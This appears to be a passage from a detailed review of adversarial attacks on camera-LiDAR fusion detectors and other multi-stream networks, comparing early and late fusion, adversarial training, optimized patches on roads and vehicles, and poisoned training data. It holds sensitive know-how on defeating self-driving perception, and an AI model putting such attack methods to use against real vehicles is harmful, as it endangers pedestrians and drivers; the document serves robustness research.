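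Whole-image training looked better against black-box image attacks. The researchers computed the disturbances on a single-sensor detector with the same adversarial training, then transferred them to the fused detector. Fused detectors with whole-image training were clearly more robust than those without adversarial training. LiDAR training showed no such effect. The researchers also tried training YOLO-Early on disturbances computed on YOLO-RGB, but this greatly reduced its accuracy on clean data, and they left the idea to future work on simpler tasks.

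Wang and colleagues conclude that fused detectors withstand single-sensor attacks better than single-sensor detectors, both before and after adversarial training. They are more cautious when discussing the results, where they acknowledge that the advantage largely disappears after training if the attack is confined to the cars. This would be expected if training helps YOLO-RGB but does little for the fused models. The conclusion is therefore too broad for the car-only attack, which the researchers consider more realistic.

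### The side effect on the other sensor

Training the fused models on attacks against one sensor also changed how they responded to attacks on the other. Wang and colleagues call this effect a cross-channel externality. They measured it by testing the models on attacks against the sensor that had not been attacked in training.

Training on whole-image attacks sharply reduced robustness to both kinds of LiDAR attack, and early fusion generally kept a higher score than late fusion in this test. Training on image attacks inside the cars' boxes caused a smaller but noticeable loss. Training on LiDAR attacks usually weakened the detectors against image attacks, though less sharply. The one exception was YOLO-Late, whose robustness to image attacks was essentially unchanged after training on attacks on the LiDAR points of cars.

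The linear model with two distance sensors, A and the less accurate B, illustrates part of this pattern. If the training data contain an extra disturbance of fixed size and random sign, it adds the square of its size to the affected sensor's variance, and the most accurate weights shift accordingly. The last column gives the variance of the estimate once the disturbance is gone, so lower is better.

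| Disturbance during training | Weight of A | Weight of B | Variance on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| size 1 in A | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| size 2 in A | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.43 |
| size 2 in A and B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.97 |

Training on disturbances in A moves weight to B, so an attacker who can tamper with B has more influence on the fused estimate. The estimate also gets worse on clean data, and both effects grow with the size of the disturbance. With a disturbance of size 2, the fused estimate is worse than sensor A alone, whose variance is 1. This resembles the result for the fused detectors that performed worse than YOLO-RGB after LiDAR training.

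The model does not reproduce one important finding. In the table, training on disturbances in A always reduces A's leverage, but the real detectors often became more vulnerable to attacks on the sensor whose disturbances they had trained on. A shift of reliance from one sensor to the other cannot explain that, so the cause must be overfitting, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or something like it.

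### Training against attacks on both sensors

If training on one sensor shifts the problem to the other, training on both at once seems the natural remedy. Kim and Ghosh had proposed this for random noise in classification in their 2019 analysis. Wang and colleagues tested it against optimized attacks on object detectors.

The results were better than with single-sensor training, but still uneven. YOLO-Early became more robust to attacks on the whole image and on the whole point cloud than it had been with ordinary training, though the researchers concede that the gain "isn't especially striking". YOLO-Late also improved against attacks on the whole point cloud, but it still did worse on image attacks than before any adversarial training. Both models got worse against attacks that moved only the points on cars.

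The last row of the table above suggests why the gain might be limited. The two weights must add up to 1, so no training can reduce the leverage of both sensors at once. Joint training only prevents the weights from shifting as far as they do when one sensor alone is disturbed. A deep network can also learn to make its encoders less sensitive, but it must still rely on at least one of the sensors for information.

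Joint training on disturbances inside the cars' bounding boxes almost always worked better than joint training on whole-input disturbances, even when the test attack covered the whole image or point cloud. Wang and colleagues found this very surprising, since one would expect a network to do best against the attack it was trained on. The result fits their view that training on unrestricted attacks makes a detector learn the wrong thing.

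Training AVOD on one sensor slightly improved its robustness on that sensor instead of damaging it, but still reduced its robustness on the other. Joint training made it far more robust to image attacks than single-sensor training did, and about as robust to LiDAR attacks as LiDAR training did. In the appendix that reports these results, the researchers write that training on a sensor can make a fused model robust on that sensor, and that joint training is needed for both. This is more optimistic than the abstract, which states that joint training "does not significantly boost adversarial robustness".

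The poor results for adversarial training may therefore be specific to the YOLO models or the training settings. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reported a significant gain for feature-level fusion from combining adversarial training with removing noise from the features.

### The reversal between versions

The first version of the paper, from June 2020, was titled *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception*. Its abstract reported that late fusion was more robust than early fusion. It covered binary classification as well as object detection and did not mention adversarial training. The published abstract covers only detection, reports that early fusion is more robust, and is mostly about adversarial training. It doesn't mention the earlier result or explain the change.

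The change of tasks, different detectors or stronger attacks could each have reversed the ranking. The final version deserves more weight because it passed peer review and has the fuller set of experiments. But the same research group obtained both rankings while studying the same general question with the same two kinds of sensor, which suggests that the result is sensitive to choices that have little to do with the stage at which the sensor data are fused. Readers can also confuse the two versions, because a preprint keeps its original date when its authors revise it, so a citation dated 2020 can refer to either ranking.

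### A small test and no direct repeat

The test set of 202 frames is small for this comparison. Because mAP gives each class equal weight, each detection in the rarest class can affect it most, and cyclists are much rarer than cars in most driving data. If the test frames contained 30 cyclists, for example, finding one more could raise the average precision for cyclists by about 0.03 and the mAP by about 0.01. That is roughly the entire gap between YOLO-Early and YOLO-Late on clean data. The substantial difference under whole-image attacks is less likely to be due to chance, but where the results were nearly tied, either design could have a modest advantage that the test didn't detect.

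The study includes no decision-level model, so it gives no reason to prefer either fusion design to separate subsystems of the kind Mobileye recommends. It does not show how such subsystems would have compared with YOLO-Early under a camera attack.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have directly replicated the study by comparing input-level with feature-level fusion of camera and LiDAR under optimized attacks. Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) ran the later test closest in design, in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*. They also compared stacking the channels at the input with using two encoders and concatenating their features, but they used colour and near-infrared satellite images and attacked the training data instead of the sensor. Neither design was significantly more robust.

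Like the preliminary experiments of Yang and colleagues, *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) provides some evidence against the ranking. In this study of financial data drawn as images, two-branch late fusion often degraded more gracefully than stacked channels when an attack altered only one view. The broader claim that a fused model resists attacks better than a single-sensor model also has exceptions. In *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023), a recognizer that merges colour and depth features was almost as vulnerable to patches in the colour image as a network that used colour alone.

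Later authors do not always describe the study accurately. A table in *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, lists the study as a defence that uses adversarial training for a 3D fusion detector on KITTI. The study's main experiments used 2D detectors and Waymo data, and most of the adversarial training in them did not work.

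## Studies that compared early and late fusion on other data

On data other than camera and LiDAR, later fusion has performed better than earlier fusion under optimized attacks, in some tests by more than 40 percentage points. Results have been mixed under random noise and simulated weather, and neither approach has been clearly better when training data was poisoned.

### Video frames and film reviews

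The widest gaps come from preliminary experiments that Yang and colleagues describe in an appendix. The first used UCF-101, a collection of short videos that each show a human action. A network classified the action from two to five frames of a video, treated as separate views. The attack altered only one frame.

The early-fusion model joined the frames into one larger input for a single convolutional network. The late-fusion model processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs, which is decision-level fusion. With two frames, the attack cut the early model's accuracy from 69.7 to 16.3 per cent and the late model's from 72.4 to 46.9 per cent. With three, four and five frames, the early model scored 20.8, 20.0 and 22.5 per cent under attack, while the late model scored 62.0, 66.7 and 67.0 per cent. On clean frames, the early model's accuracy stayed between 68 and 71 per cent and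 the late model's between 72 and 74 per cent.

Simple averaging can explain why extra frames help the late model so much. Suppose every clean frame gives the right action a probability of 0.6 and the best wrong action 0.2, while the one attacked frame gives the right action 0 and the wrong action 1. With two frames, the averages are 0.3 for the right action and 0.6 for the wrong one, so the attack succeeds. With five frames, they are 0.48 and 0.36, so the model chooses the right action.

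This protection depends on a cap on each frame's output. In their main experiments, on cooking videos, Yang and colleagues also averaged three streams' raw class scores, which have no upper limit. Attacking any one stream cut the model's accuracy at naming the action from 27.6 per cent to zero. The appendix does not specify which kind of output the UCF-101 model averaged, so the cap is only a possible reason for the difference.

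The early model also combined its frames in an unusual way. The researchers concatenated them "over their spatial dimensions", which suggests that the frames lay side by side in one large picture. The same spot in two frames would then be far apart, and the first layers of a convolutional network combine only neighbouring pixels. YOLO-Early stacks colour and depth at the same pixel, where the first layer can compare them. The UCF-101 result is therefore weak evidence against stacked channels.

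The second experiment used MOSI, a set of filmed movie reviews. The model had to decide from video, sound and text whether a reviewer's opinion was positive or negative. The early-fusion model was a transformer, a network built from attention layers. When the attack altered the sound, the early-fusion model scored 15.9 per cent and the late-fusion model 56.9 per cent. The scores were 18.2 and 51.2 per cent for video, and 27.5 and 39.1 per cent for text. The late-fusion scores match those of the feature-level model in the main experiments almost exactly.

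The late model scored 79.8 per cent on clean data, but it was close to guessing (50 per cent on this task) after a video attack and worse than guessing after a text attack. Its advantage is that the attacker could force the wrong answer less often. The appendix gives no clean score for the transformer, so the size of its drop is unknown. The two models also differ in much more than where they merge the streams.

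### Two pictures of one gold price

*When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* comes closer to a controlled comparison. It represents the previous 15 trading days of the Shanghai gold price as two images, a chart of price and volume and a grid of technical indicators. A network uses them to predict whether the price will rise or fall the next day. The early version stacks the images as two channels. The late version gives each image its own encoder and merges the features, so the study compares input-level with feature-level fusion.

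The score is a correlation between predictions and outcomes, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right). For the smaller of two network types, the early version scored 0.089 on clean data and the late version 0.121. At the largest attack budget in the main tests, an attack on the price chart lowered the early score to −0.104 and the late score to −0.029, and an attack on the indicator grid lowered them to −0.094 and 0.084. Both clean scores were barely above guessing, and the gap of about 0.03 between them is no larger than the usual variation between training runs, but the gap of 0.18 under the indicator attack is much larger.

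When the attack altered the price chart, stacking a second, clean image with it gave the early-fusion network almost no protection. The network's performance fell by up to 0.193, compared with up to 0.197 for a network that received only the chart.

When the attack altered both images, the early version fell to −0.317 and the late version to −0.072, a wider gap than under either single-view attack. Shielding does not explain this gap, because neither encoder in the late version received a clean image. Late fusion's lead must come at least partly from something else. The cause may be the second encoder or the training, which rewarded the late network when its two branches agreed, although the paper describes the reward's effect on robustness as secondary and inconsistent.

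### Colour and near-infrared images

A team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States wrote two papers on overhead images in colour and near-infrared, the light just beyond visible red. Plants look bright in near-infrared, and it passes through haze more easily than visible light. Both papers compare input-level fusion, which adds near-infrared as a fourth channel, with feature-level fusion.

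Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of architecture on robustness and interpretability of multispectral deep neural networks*, first measured how much each design relied on each stream. They shuffled one stream among the test images, so that a colour image of one aircraft came with the near-infrared image of another, and recorded the relative loss of accuracy:

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{accuracy after shuffling}}{\text{accuracy}}$$

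If accuracy fell from 92 to 69 per cent, for example, the reliance on the shuffled stream would be 0.25. Measuring YOLO-Early the same way would show how much it uses its LiDAR input.

All designs were about 92 per cent accurate at sorting aircraft into five types, but early fusion relied more on colour and late fusion relied more on near-infrared. Godfrey and colleagues suggest this is because colour fills three of the early network's four input channels, whereas the late network's final layers receive 512 features from each stream.

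Results on a second task contradict this explanation. The networks had to label every pixel of a satellite image as ground, foliage, building, water or road. Both designs relied mainly on colour, and late fusion did so even more than early fusion. But the researchers trained only one network of each design for this task, so chance may have affected the results.

They then applied 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, including noise, blur and weather effects. In the aircraft task, the designs lost similar amounts of accuracy when the corruption affected every channel. Early fusion lost slightly more when the corruption affected colour than when it affected near-infrared, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In the labelling task, late fusion withstood corruption of the near-infrared stream better, while early fusion did better when the corruption affected everything.

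In the team's other paper, Bishoff and colleagues simulated more realistic weather for the labelling task. Fresh snow reflects less near-infrared than visible light, and haze also blocks less near-infrared, so the simulated weather disturbed the colour stream more. They scored the overlap between predicted and true areas from 0 to 1. On clean images, early fusion scored 0.769 and late fusion 0.764. The scores were 0.65 and 0.50 in snow, and 0.61 and 0.53 in haze.

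In snow, the gap between early and late fusion varied widely between classes. For water, early fusion scored 0.75 and late fusion 0.18, while for ground they scored 0.68 and 0.60. In haze, a network that received only near-infrared scored 0.67, so the early-fusion network would have done better without its colour channels.

The same researchers also poisoned a tenth of the training images with misleading examples so that the trained network would mislabel certain areas when triggered. Three versions of this attack had success rates of 93.2, 93.2 and 90.1 per cent against early fusion and 93.7, 92.8 and 91.1 per cent against late fusion. A poisoned network has learned the attacker's rule as part of its task, so there is little reason to expect the merge point to matter.

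Bishoff and colleagues conclude that the extra near-infrared band improves accuracy but reduces robustness to attacks. Their results hardly support this, since in two of the three versions one of the fused networks was slightly harder to attack than the colour-only network. They also contrast their result with that of Wang and colleagues, whom they credit with finding late fusion more robust. That ranking appeared in the first version of Wang and colleagues' paper but not in the published one.

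### Spoken digits and noisy speech

In a digit-recognition experiment by Barnum and colleagues, networks that merged images and sound in the first layer mostly handled random noise better than those that merged them later. Clean images were easier to classify than clean sound, so the researchers trained the compared networks on noisier images, which made the two streams about equally useful. They saw similar trends at other training noise levels.

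This design holds more constant than most, but perhaps not everything. The versions that merge later have some weights fixed at zero, so the version that merges in the first layer seems to have the most adjustable weights, and some of its lead may come from this extra capacity.

An earlier study of speech recognition, *Investigations on End-to-End Audiovisual Fusion* (2018), found instead that merging sound and video early gave substantially worse results than merging them higher in the network. The study suggests that the cause may be the very different number of input values in the two streams. Compressing the video data before the merge improved the accuracy of early fusion, which supports this explanation.

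### What each ranking covers

| Study and data | Merge points compared | Disturbance | Optimized against the model? | Ranking | Size of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, video frames | input v. decision level | one frame of two to five | yes | later ahead | 31 to 47 percentage points |
| Yang and colleagues, film reviews | early in a transformer v. feature level | one stream of three | yes | later ahead | 41 points for sound, 33 for video, 12 for text |
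| *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, gold price | input v. feature level | one image of two | yes | later ahead | 0.08 or 0.18 in correlation |
| *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks*, gold price | input v. feature level | both images | yes | later ahead | 0.25 in correlation |
| Godfrey and colleagues, aircraft | input v. feature level | ordinary corruption of one or both streams | no | no clear ranking | small |
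| Godfrey and colleagues, land cover | input v. feature level | ordinary corruption of near-infrared | no | later ahead | shown only in a plot |
| Bishoff and colleagues, land cover | input v. feature level | snow and haze in both streams | no | earlier ahead | 0.15 in snow, 0.08 in haze |
| Bishoff and colleagues, land cover | input v. feature level | poisoned training data | no | no clear ranking | 1 point or less |
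| Barnum and colleagues, digits | first layer v. later layers | random noise in both streams | no | earlier usually ahead | shown only in plots |
| *Investigations on End-to-End Audiovisual Fusion*, speech | input v. higher layers | several noise levels | no | later ahead | "substantially worse" for early fusion |

The rows with random noise are weak evidence of how a network handles optimized attacks. Suppose a unit in a network adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel moves up or down by 1 at random, most of the changes cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 1. An attacker who knows the weights can choose each direction so that all the changes add up, which moves the sum by 100. A network can therefore withstand strong random noise and still fail under a much fainter optimized pattern.

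None of these comparisons covers missing data, such as when a camera stops sending images. The nearest equivalent is shuffling a stream, as Godfrey and colleagues did, but shuffling still gives the network normal images, only the wrong ones. A blank input is unlike anything in ordinary training, so a network may respond to it quite differently.

### Why the rankings disagree

The best-supported explanation is that early and late fusion rely on different streams. Godfrey and colleagues measured reliance and robustness separately, and found that greater reliance on a stream mostly went with greater losses when that stream was corrupted. In the land-cover task, late fusion used near-infrared less than early fusion did, and lost less when near-infrared was corrupted. Early fusion did better in snow and haze, which mainly affect colour. Which design was more robust therefore depended on which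 stream was disturbed. This evidence is still correlational, because nobody changed a network's reliance while keeping its merge point fixed.

The share of attacked streams also mattered in two studies. On UCF-101, when one frame in five was attacked instead of one in two, accuracy under attack was 20 points higher for the late model and 6 points higher for the early model. In the gold-price study, both designs performed worse when both images were attacked instead of one, and the gap between them widened.

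When an attack on every stream is strong enough, the merge point may make little difference to the outcome. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed clothing that hides its wearer from colour and thermal cameras at the same time. They tested it on detectors with early, mid-level and late fusion, and on separate colour and thermal detectors. On average, the clothing hid the wearer in 99.6 per cent of simulated cases and 71.0 per cent of physical ones. If the four kinds of detector count equally in the simulated average, none can have a rate below 98.4 per cent, so their rates can differ by at most 1.6 percentage points. The physical average allows larger differences.

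A strong attack can hide differences between designs even when it alters only one stream. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Vulnerability to Adversarial Examples on Multimodal Data Fusion in Deep Learning*, attacked a feature-level network that labels the pixels of colour and thermal street scenes. At the smallest budget, the network kept 53 per cent of its clean score when the attack altered the colour image, 55 per cent when it altered the thermal image and 35 per cent when it altered both. At four times that budget, it kept 29, 33 and 27 per cent. Leaving one stream clean therefore saved 18 to 20 percentage points at the smallest budget but only 2 to 6 at the higher one, where a comparison of two designs could easily show no difference.

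Those figures are for an attack that takes several small steps. At the smallest budget, a cruder one-step attack on the colour image did more damage, leaving only 42 per cent of the clean score. The multi-step attack should be able to do at least as much damage, so Yu and colleagues probably did not find the worst disturbance. If an attack falls further short of the worst disturbance on one design than on another, the first design will look more robust than it is. In the gold-price study, at least, late fusion led at both the smallest and largest budgets reported for each single-view attack.

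Late fusion led on frames from one video and on two drawings of one price series. In both cases the streams contain much the same information, and this redundancy is a plausible reason for the lead, though that remains mostly conjecture. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) gives some theoretical support. It derives a lower bound on the disturbance that a two-stream late-fusion model can withstand, and the bound is higher when each stream alone separates the right class from its closest competitor more clearly. Redundant streams are more likely to meet that condition. But the bound covers only late fusion, and none of these studies varied the redundancy of its streams while holding their number constant.

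Network capacity is another conjectural explanation. A late-fusion network with two encoders usually has more parameters than an early-fusion network with one, which could help it on the gold-price data. Godfrey and colleagues considered capacity as an explanation for their land-cover results, but pointed out that it could not explain why early fusion did better than late fusion. Wang and colleagues' YOLO-Late has two backbones, but the extra one did not help it.

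The studies differ in pretraining, and no one has tested how this affects the ranking of early and late fusion. Godfrey and colleagues started from networks trained on ordinary colour images and copied the weights for red light to the near-infrared channel, whereas Wang and colleagues trained their fusion models from scratch. The gold-price study used both a small network and a larger one pretrained on photographs. With late fusion, the small network still scored 0.084 under the strongest indicator attack in the main tests, while the pretrained one scored −1.000, meaning it was wrong every time. The networks also differed in size and architecture, so the result does not show which difference was responsible. However, the choice of network made a far larger difference here than the choice between early and late fusion did for the small network.

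## Camera patches against detectors that also use LiDAR

Cheng and colleagues (ICLR 2024) tested whether a detector is safe as long as one of its sensors is not attacked, a question that comparisons of early and late fusion cannot settle. They had full access to the parameters of six camera-LiDAR detectors. They changed only the camera images, using adversarial patches meant to make objects disappear, and left the LiDAR data unchanged. A patch on a vehicle pushed the vehicle's average detection score below the usual cut-off in all six detectors. A patch on the road hid nearby objects from two of them.

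### A camera the detectors could almost do without

The camera looks like an unpromising target, because these detectors place boxes in 3D and get most of their accuracy from LiDAR. DeepInteraction, one of the six, has a published mAP of 0.699 with both sensors and 0.692 with LiDAR alone. Two separately developed detectors share the name BEVFusion. BEVFusion-PKU scores 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with cameras alone. BEVFusion-MIT scores 0.664, 0.576 and 0.333 respectively.

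Cheng and colleagues also replaced a growing share of the camera's pixels, or of the LiDAR's points, with random values. The fused detectors lost much more accuracy when the LiDAR data was corrupted than when the camera data was. By both measures, the camera contributes little, but both are averages over many objects, and neither involves an optimized pattern.

### Finding the vulnerable parts of an image

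Before designing their patches, Cheng and colleagues mapped where in an image a disturbance does the most damage. Testing one location at a time would take too long, so they optimized a pattern *p* and a mask *M* together:

$$\min_{p,\,M}\; L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda L_{\text{mask}},\qquad x' = x\odot(1-M)+p\odot M$$

Here *x* is the original image and *x′* the altered one. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each small area, where 0 keeps the original pixels and 1 replaces them with the pattern. The first loss is the average squared confidence of the detected objects, so it falls as objects disappear. The second is the average squared value of the mask, so it rises as the pattern covers more of the image. *λ* sets the relative weight of the two losses.

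Suppose covering a pedestrian lowers the first loss by 0.20, covering an equally large piece of road lowers it by 0.01, and covering either one adds 0.05 to the weighted mask loss. The optimization then covers the pedestrian but not the road. The finished mask is the sensitivity map, with high values where a disturbance lowers the first loss by more than it adds to the weighted mask loss.

Such a map differs from the heat maps researchers use to see which pixels a network bases its answer on. Those heat maps would normally highlight the pedestrian. The road beside her provides little evidence of whether she is there, but a pattern on it can still make some detectors miss her.

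Cheng and colleagues averaged the maps over ten scenes. They called a detector object-sensitive if the mean value on objects was more than three times the mean value elsewhere, and globally sensitive otherwise. DeepInteraction, TransFusion, UVTR and PointAugmenting were object-sensitive, as was BEVFormer, a camera-only detector included for comparison. The two BEVFusion detectors were globally sensitive. The threshold of three is a choice, so detectors just above and just below it may behave similarly.

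To check the maps, they put separate test patches on the road and on pedestrians. The road patch had no significant effect on DeepInteraction but lowered BEVFusion-PKU's score for pedestrians across the scene. The patches on pedestrians affected both detectors. These results support the maps, but only for attacks that hide objects, because the first loss does not reward creating false ones.

### A patch on the road and a patch on the car

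The main tests used nuScenes, a public dataset recorded by cars with six cameras and a 360-degree LiDAR. The table shows each detector's mAP with and without the road patch, and its average confidence when detecting one vehicle with and without a patch on the vehicle's rear.

| Detector | Sensitive areas | mAP, road patch | Score of patched vehicle | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | whole image | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 | 76% |
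| BEVFusion-MIT | whole image | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 | 69% |
| TransFusion | objects | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 | 89% |
| DeepInteraction | objects | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 | 83% |
| UVTR | objects | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 | 79% |
| PointAugmenting | objects | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 | 76% |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | objects | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 | 90% |

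The road patch more than halved BEVFusion-PKU's mAP and cut BEVFusion-MIT's by 38 per cent, but it hardly changed the mAP of the other four fused detectors. BEVFusion-PKU's average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242.

All of these results come from a single recording, made while the car stood at a traffic light. Cheng and colleagues optimized the patch on the first half and tested it on the second. The traffic changed between the halves, so the patch had to work on road users it had not been optimized for. The road and buildings stayed the same, so the test gives little evidence of whether the patch would work at another junction. This setup fits the attack they assume, in which the attacker records the site beforehand.

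The results for the patch on the vehicle also come from one recording, in which the car follows its target. The target's average detection score across the six fused detectors fell by 79 per cent, from 0.728 to 0.156. Cheng and colleagues counted detections as valid if they scored at least 0.3, and with the patch the target's average score was below that for every fused detector. The patch did not reduce detection of other objects, for which the average mAP was 0.954 before and 0.955 after.

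The score of BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, fell by 90 per cent, so fusion may have reduced the attack's effect but did not prevent the failure. The reduction is uncertain because BEVFormer differs from the fused detectors in more than its lack of LiDAR, and TransFusion, one of the fused detectors, lost almost as much. The test also used only one target vehicle, which could easily account for a gap of ten points.

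Fusion looks worse when compared with the published one-sensor scores. Training BEVFusion-PKU without a camera lowers its mAP by about 4 per cent, whereas the road patch lowered it by 57 per cent. The two figures come from different test data, but the difference is so large that BEVFusion-PKU would almost certainly have done better at that traffic light with its camera switched off. The detector has no mechanism for switching the camera off, and a disturbance in the image features reaches the fused features through the weights that join them.

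The detection heads may explain part of what happened to the patched vehicle. Each of these detectors ends in a transformer that starts from a list of candidates, called queries, and turns each one into a possible object. DeepInteraction and TransFusion build their candidates from LiDAR features, but they use the fused features to choose which LiDAR features to sample. If a patch weakens the fused features at the vehicle's position, the head may never sample the clean LiDAR data there. These two detectors lost the most, while UVTR, whose initial candidates are the same for every scene, lost somewhat less. This order fits the explanation, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only six detectors and one vehicle.

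### Distance, light and real photographs

The road patch works only at close range. In another test on BEVFusion-PKU, a larger patch cut mAP by 65 per cent at 7 metres and 59 per cent at 9 metres, but by only 9 per cent at 9.5 metres and almost nothing at 10. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so it would normally have detected the pedestrians well before the patch took effect. The danger is greater for a car that has stopped next to the patch and is about to move.

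Cheng and colleagues suggest that the patch weakens with distance because it fills fewer pixels. That explanation seems incomplete, since a flat patch covers only about 15 per cent fewer pixels at 9.5 metres than at 9. The score cut-off of 0.3 may make the change more abrupt, because an object counts as detected again as soon as its score passes it.

The individual results also vary widely. At 8 metres, the patch reduced the detector's average precision for vehicles by 84 per cent, but at 8.5 metres the loss was 3 per cent. Rotating the patch by five degrees at 8 metres reduced the loss to 1 per cent, while rotating it by ten degrees brought the loss back to 44 per cent. Probably one optimized patch happens to suppress vehicles and the next happens to suppress barriers or bicycles, since no simple effect of distance or angle would produce this pattern. The overall mAP varies less, but a single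 figure from this study could have been quite different on a second run.

Patches on a vehicle work from further away if they are large enough. In a driving simulator, the largest patch tested lowered DeepInteraction's score for the vehicle by 90 per cent at 5 metres and 78 per cent at 15 metres. The smallest lowered it by 79 per cent at 5 metres but only 4 per cent at 15 metres.

To test a printed patch, Cheng and colleagues photographed three volunteers on a closed road, with and without the patch on the ground. The volunteers stood where pedestrians had stood in a nuScenes recording. The researchers then replaced the front camera image in 30 recorded frames with their photographs and kept the LiDAR data. BEVFusion-PKU's average score for the three people was 0.672 without the patch, almost the same as for the original pedestrians, and 0.217 with it. At another time of day, the score fell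 from 0.663 to 0.253.

The photographs show that the pattern still works when printed and photographed in real light. The test was physical only for the camera, because no LiDAR scanned the volunteers or the patch. This omission probably matters little, since a flat sheet on the ground has almost no shape for a LiDAR to measure. The patch has not been tested on a moving car, whose tracking software might keep track of a pedestrian through a few missed frames. Cheng and colleagues ruled out such a trial because of its cost and danger.

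### The image encoder matters too

The road patch worked on only two detectors, and Cheng and colleagues noticed that both used a Swin Transformer as their image backbone. It did not work on DeepInteraction, UVTR, TransFusion and BEVFormer, which used ResNet, a convolutional network. This may explain the difference, because a patch's influence spreads more slowly through ResNet's small neighbourhoods than through Swin Transformer's attention layers.

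They tested the idea by retraining BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet50 in place of Swin Transformer. The new sensitivity map was more concentrated on objects. This is the most useful experiment in the paper for judging early fusion, because the detector's vulnerability changed even though it still merged camera and LiDAR in the same way. If two detectors with different merge points also use different image encoders, any difference in their vulnerability may therefore come from the encoders.

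The evidence is a map from an experiment on one detector, with no measurement of how much mAP falls under the road patch. Cheng and colleagues still recommend ResNet50 as the safer choice. It can only be safer against patches placed away from their targets, because the patch on the vehicle also hid the vehicle from the ResNet-based detectors.

Later work on camera-only detectors gives a second reason for caution. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) used posters that resemble ordinary road surface to make detectors report vehicles that were not there. With ResNet50 and Swin Transformer backbones respectively, BEVFormer reported a false vehicle within two metres of the poster in 45 and 37 per cent of attempts, BEVDet in 63 and 60 per cent, and BEVDet4D in 49 and 39 per cent. Without a poster, the rates were below 2 per cent. ResNet50 gave no protection,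 perhaps because the false vehicle appears at the poster, so the disturbance doesn't have to spread beyond it.

A patch on the road had barely affected BEVFormer when Cheng and colleagues used it to try to hide objects. A detector can evidently be object-sensitive under one kind of attack and still be vulnerable to another kind on empty road. None of the poster tests involved LiDAR, which would register a flat road where the camera network detects a vehicle, so a fused detector might resist attacks that create false objects better than attacks that hide real ones.

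Li, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, also found that changes outside the target can fool camera-only detectors. They rendered an optimized 3D object beside vehicles in recorded camera images, leaving the vehicles unaltered, and the detectors then missed or misplaced those vehicles. Li and colleagues attribute this to excessive reliance on context, meaning which things usually appear near each other. If they are right, the weakness comes partly from the training data, and changing the backbone would not remove it.

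### What PointAugmenting says about early fusion

None of the six fused detectors merges raw camera and LiDAR data in its first layer. The closest, PointAugmenting, runs the camera image through a convolutional backbone, attaches the resulting features to the LiDAR points at the matching positions, and passes those points to the LiDAR backbone. This is one form of what Cheng and colleagues call data-level fusion.

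The patch on the vehicle lowered PointAugmenting's score by 76 per cent, within the range of 69 to 89 per cent for the five feature-level detectors. A LiDAR network can therefore receive camera information from its first layer and still miss an object that the LiDAR registers clearly. Any protection from merging at that stage was too weak to show in these results.

The result does not show how a network that stacks raw channels would have fared. PointAugmenting has no layer that could compare raw colour and depth at the same pixel, because its image backbone turns the patch into misleading features before the streams merge. The study also includes no version of PointAugmenting that merges later, so the effect of the merge point is unknown. The closest evidence on raw channels is still the near tie between YOLO-Early and YOLO-Late when the image attack was confined to the cars.

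Cheng and colleagues argue that the data-level design that turns image pixels into extra 3D points would be even easier to attack, because a disturbed image would put false points directly into the data the LiDAR network relies on. This is plausible, but they did not test such a detector.

### Attacks published since

The most informative recent test used far more scenes. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) digitally inserted a traffic cone into nuScenes recordings at 181 positions in 86 test scenes. They kept only positions where all three detectors recognized the unaltered cone, about 40 per cent of those they tried. In the condition relevant here, they optimized the cone's colours for each detector and left its shape and LiDAR returns unchanged. The last column of the table gives the share of positions where the detector's score for the cone fell below 0.3.

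| Detector | Sensors | Score, clean cone | Score, recoloured cone | Cone lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | camera and LiDAR | 0.543 | 0.028 | 100% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | camera and LiDAR | 0.443 | 0.368 | 23% |
| BEVFormer | camera | 0.793 | 0.103 | 85% |

DeepInteraction missed the cone every time, even though the current LiDAR sweep and the ten earlier ones it received all showed a normal cone. Random recolouring of about the same visual strength did not lower any detector's average score, so the optimization caused the damage, not the cone's unusual appearance.

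DeepInteraction looks more vulnerable than the camera-only detector in the table because Cui and colleagues allowed larger colour changes for the two fused detectors. With the same tighter limit for all three, both fused detectors' scores fell by less (76 per cent for DeepInteraction and 15 per cent for BEVFusion-MIT) than that of the camera-only BEVFormer (87 per cent).

BEVFusion-MIT's loss here is much smaller than the 69 per cent that Cheng and colleagues measured for the same design. Their patch could take any colour and had to work against only one vehicle in one recording, whereas the cone's colours could change only within a limit and had to work in many scenes. Either difference could explain the gap, so the newer figure does not prove that BEVFusion-MIT resists camera attacks in general.

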